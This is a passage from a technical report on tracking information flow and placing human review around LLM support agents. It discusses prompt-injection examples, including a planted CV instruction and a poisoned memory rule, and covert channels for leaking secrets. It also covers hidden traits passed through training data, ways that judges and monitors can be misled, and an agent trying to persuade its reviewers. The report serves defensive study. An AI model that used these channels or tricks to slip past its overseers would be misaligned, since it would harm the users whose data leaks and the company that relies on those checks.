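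The figures are upper limits because the task determines many of an agent's choices and the recipient has to know the code. An attacker could supply a code in an injected instruction, though the agent would have to follow it accurately. Simpler leaks need no code. In the deletion attack that Shim and colleagues tested, an observer could tell which statements were true from the ones the agent left on the page. They also cite earlier work in which web agents disclosed facts through their clicks, scrolling and navigation.

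NeuroTaint looks for implicit flows by asking a model whether the agent would have taken the same action if neutral text had replaced the source. It missed three of the 40 flows that needed this test. In one of the paper's main examples, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an attacker instead of running code. This is easier to detect than a pure implicit flow because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a text comparison could find it.

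The company can reduce this capacity by giving the agent fewer choices. If ordinary code writes 40 of the 50 sentences from a template, the wording of the other ten can carry at most 20 bits. If the planner commits to a sequence of tool calls before any secret data can influence the planner, the sequence reveals nothing about that data. Both measures make the agent less flexible, so they suit routine replies better than unusual cases.

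### Labels on prose are often guesses

The join gives a reliable result only if the original labels are right. A company can usually check who has permission to write to a database field, but it is often harder to tell where a piece of prose came from. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. They also treat the user's request as trusted by default, although users often paste in text from elsewhere. If an engineer asks an agent to fix "the bug described below" and pastes in a customer's email, the system treats the customer's words as trusted, just like the engineer's.

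Documents with several authors cause a similar problem. Suppose an internal page about known faults has 40 paragraphs by staff and one copied from Ben's ticket. A single label for the page either marks 40 reliable paragraphs as untrusted or marks Ben's paragraph as trusted. FIDES can label the fields of a structured result separately, but it can't do this for a page of prose because the page has no fields.

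Whether a disclosure is appropriate also depends on who is asking, why, and how they are related to the person concerned, as Shim and colleagues note. Ana's delivery time is routine information for a courier but could put her in danger if a violent former partner learned it. A list of permitted readers can include the courier and exclude the former partner. It cannot express that the courier needs the information on the day of the delivery but not a month later.

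Labels are more reliable when they come from the systems that control access. FlowSeal takes its labels from email sender fields, document permissions and contact lists, so it doesn't need a model to classify what is sensitive. The company could do the same for integrity by labelling each document with everyone who has permission to edit it, and by marking pasted text as untrusted. These labels will often be too strict, which slows the company's work but doesn't expose secrets.

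Costa and colleagues mention a looser option of relabeling an untrusted document as trusted if a prompt-injection classifier finds nothing wrong with it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the security guarantees. On a relabeled document, "trusted" means only that the document passed the classifier's test, even though it came from an untrusted source.

### A judge of meaning can be misled

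When a person or a model has to judge whether a summary reveals anything private, an attacker may have influenced the text they read.

Shim and colleagues used three new attacks to defeat written instructions that had looked reliable. The attacks used to develop those instructions obtained between 1.9% and 3.0% of the private items, while each new attack obtained at least 43.8%. A low failure rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence about how a judge will handle new ones.

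Stronger models make better judges. In NeuroTaint's tests, several models reviewed the 203 flows it had flagged, of which 187 were real. GPT-4.1 mini let 61 of the real flows through, while Claude Opus 4.6 let through eight. But the attacks in these tests targeted the agent, so the results do not show how well the reviewers would resist text written to deceive them.

Even a judge that interprets every message correctly can miss a leak, because noninterference compares what happens in different runs. Suppose Ben asks about an order in Ana's name. If Ana is a customer, the agent replies that it can't discuss other people's orders. If she isn't, it replies that it can't find the order. Both replies look harmless, but Ben can tell from either one whether Ana is a customer. To catch the leak, a judge that sees only one reply would have to work out what the agent would have written in the other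 case.

The company can avoid this judgement by sending the same reply in both cases, which ordinary code can enforce. More generally, restricting what the agent can release is safer than asking a judge whether an unrestricted message is safe.

### Traits hidden in training data

Research on *subliminal learning* is further evidence that inspecting text does not always reveal what it carries. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, summarised in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through number sequences, even after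 the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary prose. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the original meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, it preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

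Content that opposed the teacher's preference did not stop it from passing to the student. When a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so the filters may have missed subtle differences in meaning, but an independent model found few problems.

Later work found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The student also usually had to see the same background instructions in testing as in training. One student chose wolves in 97.9% of its answers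 with the original instructions but in 0.9% with different ones.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that LoRA is the cause. With about 26,000 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA addition chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference. Training repeatedly on a small dataset did not have the same effect. They tested their students with the same default instructions used in training, so their results do not contradict the finding that different instructions can suppress the effect.

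The effect is also strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to patterns in a model's internal activity that represent a trait and are partly specific to that model. Traits did pass between different models in some related experiments, but Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work traced the transfer to subtle cues in the text, which people and models could often spot.

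These limits offer little protection to a company that trains its next support agent on the current one's emails, because both agents may well share the same original model and background instructions. The influence graph therefore needs an arrow from the email archive to the new agent, even if reviewers found nothing wrong with any email. Emails that reviewers cleared for one training method could still pass on a trait under another.

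The models in these experiments picked up hidden traits through training, so the experiments do not show that an agent picks them up just by reading text. Most also concern simple preferences, such as favourite animals. But they show that checking the text's meaning can miss an influence that a record of its origin would reveal. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits.

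### People carry the agent's words further

Information can still influence people and other systems after it leaves the software that tracks its labels. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check their policies only before tool calls, although they note that developers can add checks on replies. But a support agent's replies are among its most consequential outputs.

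| Reader | What the reader might do | Where the influence goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Follows advice to turn off her firewall | Her own computer |
| A manager | Moves an engineer away from the import fault | Production, which keeps the fault |
| A forum user | Repeats the agent's workaround in a blog post | Web search |

The agent has no tool for changing Ana's computer or assigning engineers, but it can influence both by persuading someone who has access.

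An agent can also encounter its own claims again through public posts. Suppose the agent posts a wrong workaround on the company's help forum and a blogger rewords it. The agent later finds the blog post in a web search, and the post appears to independently confirm its original answer. The software labels the post as untrusted because it came from the web. This protects against an outsider's instructions but does not reveal that the claim began with the agent. A random code in the original post would reveal the origin only if the blogger had copied it.

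The company can add people to the graph as components, with arrows to everything they can change. But customers can talk to anyone, and an agent that answers 200 tickets a day may reach thousands of people in a month. If the company traces influence through every conversation, the reachable set soon includes almost everything and no longer helps the company decide what to watch.

The company therefore has to choose where to stop tracking the agent's influence. A reasonable choice is to include people whose decisions affect systems the company is responsible for, such as the code reviewer, the managers and the payroll clerk. The company can treat anything it receives from customers or the public as untrusted. This limits what it has to track but does not prove that the agent's influence ends with those people. The company still has to check any advice that could harm a customer before the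 agent sends it.

### Guarantees that do not depend on meaning

Some guarantees, such as the absence of a connection, still hold because ordinary code can enforce them without interpreting text. If a graph of every connection, including those through people, has no path from the agent to payroll, then the agent cannot affect payroll through paraphrase, choice of tools or hidden code. To restore this guarantee, the company would have to remove the build server's payroll credential and give the clerk a source for bonus figures that the agent cannot influence.

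A fixed destination also stays the same whatever the agent writes. Suppose ordinary code addresses every reply to the customer who opened the ticket, and the agent has no other way to send information out. If that customer is Ben, a hidden message in the reply can reach only him, unless he passes it on. If the agent also starts a new conversation for each ticket and can read only information that Ben is allowed to see, the reply cannot reveal any information he isn't allowed to see. These limits hold whether an unusual reply comes from an injection, a mistake or a goal the model acquired in training, but they do not ensure that the reply is true.

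Narrow types limit the agent's influence where the company cannot remove it. If the clerk does need the dashboard to set bonuses, the payroll form could accept only £0, £50, £100 or £150. The agent could then pass at most two bits to payroll through each entry and change each bonus by at most £150, however persuasive its notes were. The form has to enforce these options in code and limit how many entries the clerk can make, since repeated entries would add up. The agent could still cause the clerk to choose the wrong amount within those limits. To prevent that, someone would have to check whether the figures on the dashboard are true.

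## Measuring influence through a language model

If any untrusted text in the context makes a tool call untrusted, 3,800 of the support agent's 4,000 daily calls carry the untrusted label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems with different sizes, connections and mixes of agents. Some designs slowed the spread of labels, but design alone could not stop the labels from blocking useful work.

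Another approach is to measure how much an input affected an action instead of whether it could have. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with ones that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input.

### Influence in bits

*Quantitative information flow* is the part of information-flow theory that measures such amounts. Its usual measure is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. For an input X and an action Y,

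I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the action in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. If the agent takes an action with probability p and otherwise does nothing, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose half of all tickets contain a hostile instruction that raises the chance that the agent opens a pull request from 10% to 90%. The agent then opens a pull request for half of all tickets, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a ticket contains the instruction reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If half of all tickets instead contain the word "kindly", which raises the chance from 10.00% to 10.01%, the mutual information is about 0.00000002 bits.

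Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a rare attack. If only one ticket in 1,000 contains the hostile instruction, mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.0025 bits, although each hostile ticket is as dangerous as before.

### Replacing a source with neutral text

A *counterfactual test* estimates what the agent would have done without a particular source. NeuroTaint, the auditing system in *Ghost in the Agent*, uses one when its text comparisons find no link between a source and an action. Text comparisons often fail on short outputs. A £50 refund, for example, does not resemble the complaint that led to it. Shim and colleagues note that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to leakage when an output is short or restructured.

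For each source that could have reached the action, NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text in the same format, such as "No relevant information found." If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. Predicting the agent's behaviour takes less compute than running the agent again, but it is less reliable. The model also outputs a confidence score, but this is not a measured probability.

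Testing one source at a time also fails when two sources contain the same information. Suppose Ben's claim that failed imports are fixed appears both in his ticket and in a stored note. If either one were removed, the agent would still act on the other, so the test finds no influence from either. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well removing one input at a time identifies the inputs a model used. On duplicated content, the method scored between 54.0 and 68.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The company could remove all the copies together, but it would first have to identify them.

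### A comparison with FIDES

In April 2026, *Ghost in the Agent* compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES on the benchmark described earlier, which has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. The F1 score combines the share of real flows a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The last row of the table is this report's own calculation, added for comparison.

| System | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
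|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 200 | 200 | 0.667 |

The comparison is only partly fair. In 94 of the baseline's 106 false alarms, the agent used both an untrusted source and a sensitive tool, but the source had no effect on the tool call. FIDES is designed to block such paths without requiring proof that the source affected the call, so these alarms are correct by its own standard, even though they interrupt harmless work.

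The baseline's 92 misses are harder to explain. Costa and colleagues assign the joined label of the model's whole context to everything it produces, so within one session FIDES should mark any action that follows an untrusted source. But the baseline missed 23 of the 40 cases in which a source changed only the choice of action. It also reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its misses. This looks more like a problem with the test setup than a weakness of labels. Flagging every scenario would have produced a higher F1 score than the baseline's.

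Two older benchmarks test whether an agent's action was unsafe, which is closer to what FIDES is for. NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on both, with 0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of one and 0.760 each on the other. The results therefore support using NeuroTaint to find out which source affected an action, but they don't show that it would protect an agent better. It also could not replace FIDES, because it examines runs only after they finish.

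The benchmark also labels each scenario by what it is designed to cause. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. The stronger model probably ignored many of the hostile texts, so some of the flows counted as missed never occurred.

### How many runs a test needs

The company can avoid relying on a model's prediction by running the agent again, with and without the source. A single pair of runs proves little, because the model's choices are partly random. If an influence appears in a share q of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the company needs

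n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For an influence that appears in 1% of runs, the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the test needs 299 runs.

| Share of runs with the influence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With 200 tickets a day, an influence that appears in 1% of runs would show up about twice daily, but a test of 20 runs would miss it 82% of the time. The evaluation of NeuroTaint ran each scenario five times and counted a detection if the system flagged at least three runs. This is reasonable for attacks that usually work, but even a perfect detector would find a 1% influence in only about one in 100,000 of these five-run tests.

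These numbers assume the effect is unmistakable, such as an email to an attacker's address. If the agent sometimes does the same thing without the source, the company has to compare two rates. To distinguish a 10% rate of pull requests from an 11% rate, it would need nearly 15,000 runs with the source and as many without it. This allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Even then, the result applies only to the text tested, and an attacker can write a different ticket.

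### Leaving out what the answer does not need

*Screening* methods try to identify which inputs the model needs and drop the rest, along with their labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The software keeps only the documents that a less restrictive label allows, and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer from those.
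3. If the answer is nearly as likely, the model answers again from the smaller set, and the new answer gets the less restrictive label.

The second step uses *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the typical probability the model gives each token of the answer. Suppose the support agent answers a question about passwords from a staff help page and a stranger's forum post. The typical probability is 0.50 with both documents and 0.45 with the help page alone, so the perplexity rises from 2.0 to 2.2. If the company tolerates an increase of up to 0.25, the model answers again from the help page alone, and the new reply counts as trusted.

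Testing labels instead of every combination of documents greatly reduces the number of tests. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, but if each document is labeled either trusted or untrusted, only one smaller set needs testing. Siddiqui and colleagues found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on each of their three datasets. The search is guaranteed to find every suitable label only if extra documents never make the answer less likely, which isn't always true of real models.

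The method would help the support agent answer Ana after it had opened Ben's ticket, since the reply to her rarely needs any of Ben's information. It would help much less with pull requests, because a fix for a reported bug usually depends on the ticket.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) screens the context before every tool call. One version uses a second model to identify which parts of the history are relevant. The other uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. A small open model supplies the weights, and a classifier trained on 40 labelled test cases uses them to decide whether each part is relevant. The software joins the labels of the relevant parts and blanks out any part whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The agent then chooses its call based on what remains, and the user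 must confirm any call that still violates the policy.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without an attack, the agent lost 10% of its performance with the second model and 7.4% with the attention classifier. It did much worse on the Slack tasks, completing only 22% and 33%. These tasks often require acting on untrusted web pages, and such calls were refused in the tests without asking a user. Screening also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks. The classifier was trained on cases from AgentDojo, so it may be less accurate elsewhere.

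The screener's decision can carry information even though the agent never sees the text that the software blanks out. Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistake by the screener cannot compromise security because that text stays hidden, but their argument covers only the text itself. Suppose the agent is about to open a status page on an outside site, and the screener first reads Ana's record. If her account is in order, the screener judges the record irrelevant and the visit goes ahead with a public label. If her account is overdue, the screener judges the record relevant and the policy blocks the visit. The site's owner can then infer whether Ana owes money by checking whether the agent visited. Siddiqui and colleagues' method has the same gap, because the full context helps determine which documents the software drops.

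Sightline, the November 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, avoids the second answer. It examines the attention in a recorded call and removes the labels of inputs that the model doesn't seem to have used. But the model did read those inputs, so a mistake can leave output labelled as trusted when an untrusted input influenced it. The researchers used labelled examples to set the threshold for removing labels so that Sightline misses about 1% of real flows. At this setting, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels in calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects.

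Sightline removed only about 5% to 9% of all labels, because just 12% to 14% of the inputs in these calls were unnecessary. An agent with a long history may have more irrelevant text to remove. The 1% miss rate is an average over calls similar to the labelled examples, but an attacker can search for unusual text that Sightline misses much more often.

### Geometric Information Flow

In June 2026, Štorek and colleagues introduced Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which gives each part of the context a score in bits. A language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. GIF estimates how much the model's next-token probabilities would change if the numbers for one span of text were changed slightly at random.

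Let U be the random change, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction, and let Y be the next token. The quantity of interest is I(U; Y), but computing it exactly is impractical for a large model. GIF replaces the model with a simpler channel whose output is proportional to the change, plus random noise. The information that passes through this channel is

GIF = ½ log₂ det(Id + τM)

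where Id is the identity matrix and M records how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to changes in each direction. If there is only one direction, M is a single number m and the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + τm). With τ = 1 and m = 15, the score is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, enough to distinguish four equally likely possibilities.

In the researchers' main example, a company's hiring agent has instructions to recommend only candidates with five years of experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript submits a CV that contains an instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF assigns 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 to the company's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. The highest score correctly goes to the instruction that drove the recommendation, but the scores measure sensitivity to small changes,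 so 82 bits is not the amount of text the agent copied.

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on six open models. They ranked the runs by the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that belonged to a planted instruction or to private data. The table gives the probability that a run with a violation ranked above a run without one; random guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Violation | GIF | Attention |
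|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Following an injected instruction | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Following an injected instruction, with MCP tools | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Disclosing private data on the web | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The attention column uses RTBAS's scoring method without its blanking-out step, so the table does not compare two complete defences. When prompted to pick out the influential text directly, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.87 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.91 for GIF, and cost about nine times as much.

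Running the test requires knowing in advance which tokens are hostile or private, and a company would not know this. The researchers therefore also used GIF to select one to three passages for a second model to judge. The judge did between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole run. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks, judging a single passage took 27% to 37% as many tokens as judging the whole run. GIF also found an influence that AgentDojo's scoring missed. An agent sent an email to the attacker's address but with the wrong contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the information in the address to the planted instruction.

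### What the proof covers

Štorek and colleagues proved, with a proof that a computer has checked, that GIF does not understate the flow when the changes are small enough:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The theorem concerns one prompt, one span of text and one output position. It assumes that the model responds almost in proportion to very small changes around that prompt.

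Measuring the effect of small changes to an input doesn't show what an attacker could do with larger ones. Suppose the agent's memory contains a planted rule to approve any refund that mentions case 7319. For an ordinary ticket, slightly changing the numbers that represent its words has almost no effect on the decision, so the ticket gets a low score. That score is accurate for that ticket, but an attacker can still get a refund by submitting a different ticket that mentions the case number.

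GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which makers of closed models do not provide. The researchers found that a small open model could stand in for one up to 200 times larger with almost no loss in detecting violations. This makes the method more practical, but the theorem then applies to the small model, not the one that acted.

GIF scores also shrink when the model is confident. For a choice between two tokens, m = s²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token and s measures how strongly the text shifts the odds. With s² = 60 and τ = 1, the scores are:

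| Probability of the chosen token | m | GIF score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2.00 bits |
| 99% | 0.59 | 0.34 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 0.04 bits |

A hostile instruction that leaves the model almost certain can therefore score lower than one that leaves it undecided. Models are often this certain. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs of a widely used open model, the alternatives together had less than a 1% chance. On the most confident outputs, Sightline scored 19 to 34 points higher than a measure of the kind GIF uses.

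The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every piece of text that feeds into the same two-way choice, so it does not change how those pieces rank by influence. This may be part of why GIF does well in tests that rank text. A rule that clears every input below a fixed threshold, such as half a bit, would be much less safe, because it would clear the instruction in the last two rows.

### Ranking components and removing them

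The company can reasonably use these scores to decide which calls to examine first. A reviewer with time for 100 of the day's untrusted calls would do better to check those in which the ticket scored highest than the first 100 to arrive. The reviewer should also check some low-scoring calls at random, since an attack may be among them.

A low score alone does not justify removing a component from oversight. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can determine the output even when the model pays it little attention or barely responds to small changes in it. Štorek and colleagues, however, claim that their method, GIF, can certify that no information flowed. In their example, an agent uses private notes to write a public comment. The comment includes a neighbour's name but not a street address, and GIF gives the address a score of zero. This is evidence that small changes to the address would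 not have affected the comment, but replacing it with something very different might have.

Leaving text out of the model's context is a better reason to relax a check than a low influence score. If ordinary code excludes a ticket without reading it, the ticket cannot affect the answer unless its content also arrives by another path. If a screener reads the ticket before deciding whether to exclude it, the company still has to account for what that decision reveals about the ticket's content.

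These methods trace actions back to text in the context, so they don't identify harmful tendencies that the model acquired in training. To measure the agent's own influence, the company can test the components that receive its output. For example, it can replace the support agent's notes with neutral text, run the reporting agent again and compare the dashboards. If failed imports reappear on the list of open problems, the notes affect what managers see, and the company should give the memory a high priority. If nothing changes in 299 runs, notes like those probably have little effect on the dashboard. But the agent can write different notes later, so the memory needs oversight as long as the reporting agent reads it.

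## Choosing where to place oversight

Influence scores help a reviewer decide which calls to read first, but the influence graph is more useful for deciding where the company should put reviewers. The company picks a source, finds what it can reach, and works backwards from each serious outcome. It then looks for the cheapest set of checks that blocks every path from the source to those outcomes.

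The company can remove one path before choosing where to place oversight. The support agent sends its search queries to servers that other people run, and there are too many queries for anyone to read. If the company downloads the help sites it needs every night and lets the agent search only that copy, the queries stay inside the company. The plan below assumes this change.

### Forward and backward sets

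The *forward set* of a source is its reachable set. The *backward set* of an outcome contains every component that has a path of arrows to the outcome. A component lies on a route from the source to the outcome only if it is in both sets. Each set takes one graph search to compute.

Suppose the source is the tickets, and nobody has yet discovered that the build server holds a payroll credential. Apart from the tickets themselves, the overlaps are:

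| Serious outcome | Components in both sets |
|---|---|
| A harmful email | Support agent, memory, email |
| A misleading dashboard | Support agent, memory, reporting agent, dashboard |
| A harmful change to production | Support agent, memory, pull requests, build server, production |

The customer records are in all three backward sets because the agent reads them. But no arrow leads from the tickets to the records, so the company does not need to watch the records to guard against hostile tickets. The memory is in every row because the agent can save a note from one ticket and act on it while handling another. The overlaps are the same for web pages, since their text also enters through the agent.

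### The cheapest cut

A *vertex cut* is a set of components whose removal leaves no path from the source to any serious outcome. Instead of removing those components, the company can check everything that passes through them. To compare the options, we can add each possible review to the graph as its own component, weighted by the number of items someone would have to check each day.

| Possible review | Where it sits | Items a day |
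|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Between the support agent and its tools | 4,000 |
| Merges | Between pull requests and the build server | 10 |
| Deployments | Between the build server and production | 4 |
| Payroll writes | Between the build server and payroll | 20 |
| Emails | Between the support agent and customers | 200 |
| Dashboard report | Between the reporting agent and the dashboard | 1 |

Places where a check would not help get an infinite cost. Tickets are one example, because a reviewer can't tell from reading a ticket whether its claims are true or what the agent will do with it.

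Before anyone knows about the payroll credential, the cut with the fewest reviews covers deployments, emails and the report, which takes 4 + 200 + 1 = 205 reviews a day. Once an engineer finds the credential, payroll becomes another serious outcome, and this plan leaves it exposed because code can reach payroll from the build server without a deployment. Reviewing payroll writes as well as deployments would take 24 reviews a day. Reviewing merges instead takes only 10 and protects both production and payroll, as long as the build server never runs unmerged code while it holds the credential. With emails and the report, the total is then 10 + 200 + 1 = 211 reviews a day.

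This example is small enough to solve by inspection. For larger graphs, the company can use a method that Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, which treats the costs as the capacities of pipes:

1. Add a starting point with an arrow to every source, and an end point with an arrow from every serious outcome.
2. Split each component into an entrance and an exit, joined by an arrow whose capacity is the cost of checking that component. Give every other arrow infinite capacity.
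3. Find a path from start to end with spare capacity on every arrow, and send as much flow along it as the tightest arrow allows. A path may also run backwards along an arrow that already carries flow, which cancels some of that flow.
4. Repeat until there is no such path.
5. Mark everything that one can still reach from the start through spare capacity. The cheapest cut consists of the components with a marked entrance and an unmarked exit.

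In the support deployment, four units of flow can pass through merges and deployments to production. Six more can pass through merges to payroll, which fills the merges' capacity of 10. Another 200 go through emails and one through the report, for a total of 211. Payroll writes still have room for 14 units, but no more flow can reach them. The marked entrances with unmarked exits are merges, emails and the report, so these form the cut. Every cut must carry all 211 units, so none can have a total capacity below 211.

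Programmers used minimum cuts to place security checks long before AI agents. *Automating Security Mediation Placement* (King, Jha and colleagues, 2010) applied them to Java programs. Its tool reduced the number of locations a programmer had to consider by 90%, and the tool's suggestions resembled those of experts 80% of the time. Capacities can also measure information. *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* uses the maximum flow as an upper limit on how many bits of a secret a program's output can reveal, and uses the minimum cut to check later runs against that limit.

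### What a cut guarantees

*A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (Guttman and Rowe, 2015) proves that if a source discloses nothing to a cut, it discloses nothing beyond it. The same holds for partial disclosure. If only the total of a vote passes the cut, nobody beyond it can learn from that total how an individual voted. In integrity terms, a cut through the merges guarantees the company that the agent can affect production only through what the reviewer lets in, which is the kind of guarantee that intransitive noninterference describes.

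The company can check a finished plan by deleting the oversight points from the graph and searching again from the source. If the search still reaches a serious outcome, the plan has left a path to that outcome without oversight. *Agentproof* (2026) applies a similar check to agents whose steps form an explicit graph, testing whether an approval step always comes before each sensitive tool. This test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

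Software can also compute a cut while the agent runs, as *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does before every tool call. Its graph has one starting point connected to all untrusted and private data, and an end point that follows the proposed call if the call's effect could be unsafe. Arrows from past calls have infinite capacity because those calls can't be undone. The software can therefore cut only parts of the proposed call, so it usually just decides whether to block that call.

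PACE also checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects, because a call the user wanted and one an attacker caused can follow the same path. It had the lowest or joint lowest attack rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. But when the researchers tested its parts separately on 1,167 cases, most of the improvement came from the authorisation check. The version they tested could restore a call that the cut had blocked, so the results don't measure how well a strictly enforced cut would work. A reviewer at the right place in the support company's system would therefore still need something to judge against, such as a description of the bug that a pull request is supposed to fix.

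### Reducing the email reviews

Emails account for 200 of the 211 daily reviews. Reader labels can remove most of those reviews if the company follows Microsoft's suggestion to consult a person only when an action might reveal information to someone who does not already have access to it.

Suppose the company starts a new conversation for each ticket, and for 170 of the 200 tickets the agent reads only the customer's own ticket and record, plus public help pages. A reply to Ana then has the readers

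{Ana, staff} ∩ everyone = {Ana, staff}

and ordinary code can send it. For the other 30 tickets, the agent also opens notes from other customers' cases, so only staff may read the reply until a person approves it. The plan now takes 10 + 30 + 1 = 41 reviews a day. Screening the context, as RTBAS does, might reduce this further, but each mistake by the screener could let a secret through.

The 170 unreviewed replies can't reveal another customer's information, but they can still contain false promises or dangerous advice. The company can have ordinary code insert any refund amount from an approved record, use an automated monitor to look for dangerous advice, and have a person read a random sample.

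### When the agent is the source

Now suppose the source is the support agent's own output. The forward set hardly changes, because the tickets can reach other components only through the agent. The cut stays the same, because merges, emails and the report all come after the agent. However, several safeguards that work against outsiders no longer count as protection.

| Protection | Source: hostile tickets | Source: the planner |
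|---|---|---|
| Filtering tickets for instructions | Stops some attacks | No effect |
| Hiding ticket text from the planner | Limits what a ticket can tell the planner | No effect, as the planner can do harm without the text |
| Allowing any action from a trusted context | Stops injected actions | Allows harmful ones |
| Reader labels attached by code | Limit who receives content | Still work, but the choice of actions can leak |
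| Removing a tool, credential or network route | Works | Works if the agent can't restore it |
| Human review of merges | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer, whom the agent may try to persuade |

For example, Microsoft's message-sending policy lets an agent in a trusted context post anything. If the planner is the source, the company has to drop that exception and check the readers of every message.

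An untrusted planner can also fail to follow an instruction to ask before merging. The company should therefore set the code host to block any merge that a named person has not approved, and make sure the agent cannot use that person's account.

If two cuts take about the same effort to check, the one closer to the outcome usually covers more sources. The company could check the support agent's notes as they enter the memory, but this would miss any errors the reporting agent adds later. Checking the finished report covers both agents, as well as the path to payroll through a clerk who sets bonuses from the dashboard.

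### Severity and reversibility

The algorithm counts items but ignores how long each takes to review. The ten merged changes go out in four deployments, so if each change takes ten minutes to read, reviewing the deployments takes 100 minutes, the same as reviewing the merges. The single dashboard report could summarise 200 notes. Someone who reads only the report cannot tell that customers never confirmed the import fix, so a proper review would require checking the tickets behind the figures. The company should replace the counts with estimates of how long a competent review takes and run the algorithm again.

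The algorithm also weights every outcome equally. If the company can do only 20 reviews a day, it has to leave some paths open, and should choose which ones by how much harm they could do and whether it could undo that harm. It can restore an earlier version of production within minutes, but customers may already have lost data. It can correct a payroll entry before payday much more easily than it can recover the money afterwards, and it cannot recall a sent email. An audit the next day may be enough for actions that are easy to undo, but the company has to check other actions before the agent takes them.

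*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact, then blocking the dangerous ones, allowing the low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns a similar idea into a score:

I(a) = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × data sensitivity

Here *blast radius* means how much the action could affect. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and an action that scores above a threshold needs an approval that covers only that exact action.

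A weighted sum can be low even when an action could seriously harm one person. Suppose the weights are equal, the approval threshold is 0.5, and the agent is about to email a customer telling her to delete her only backup. If irreversibility is 1 and the other two values are 0.2, the score is 1.4 / 3 ≈ 0.47, so the email goes out without approval. The company could avoid this by requiring approval for any irreversible action that could seriously harm someone, whatever its score.

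### How reliable human reviewers are

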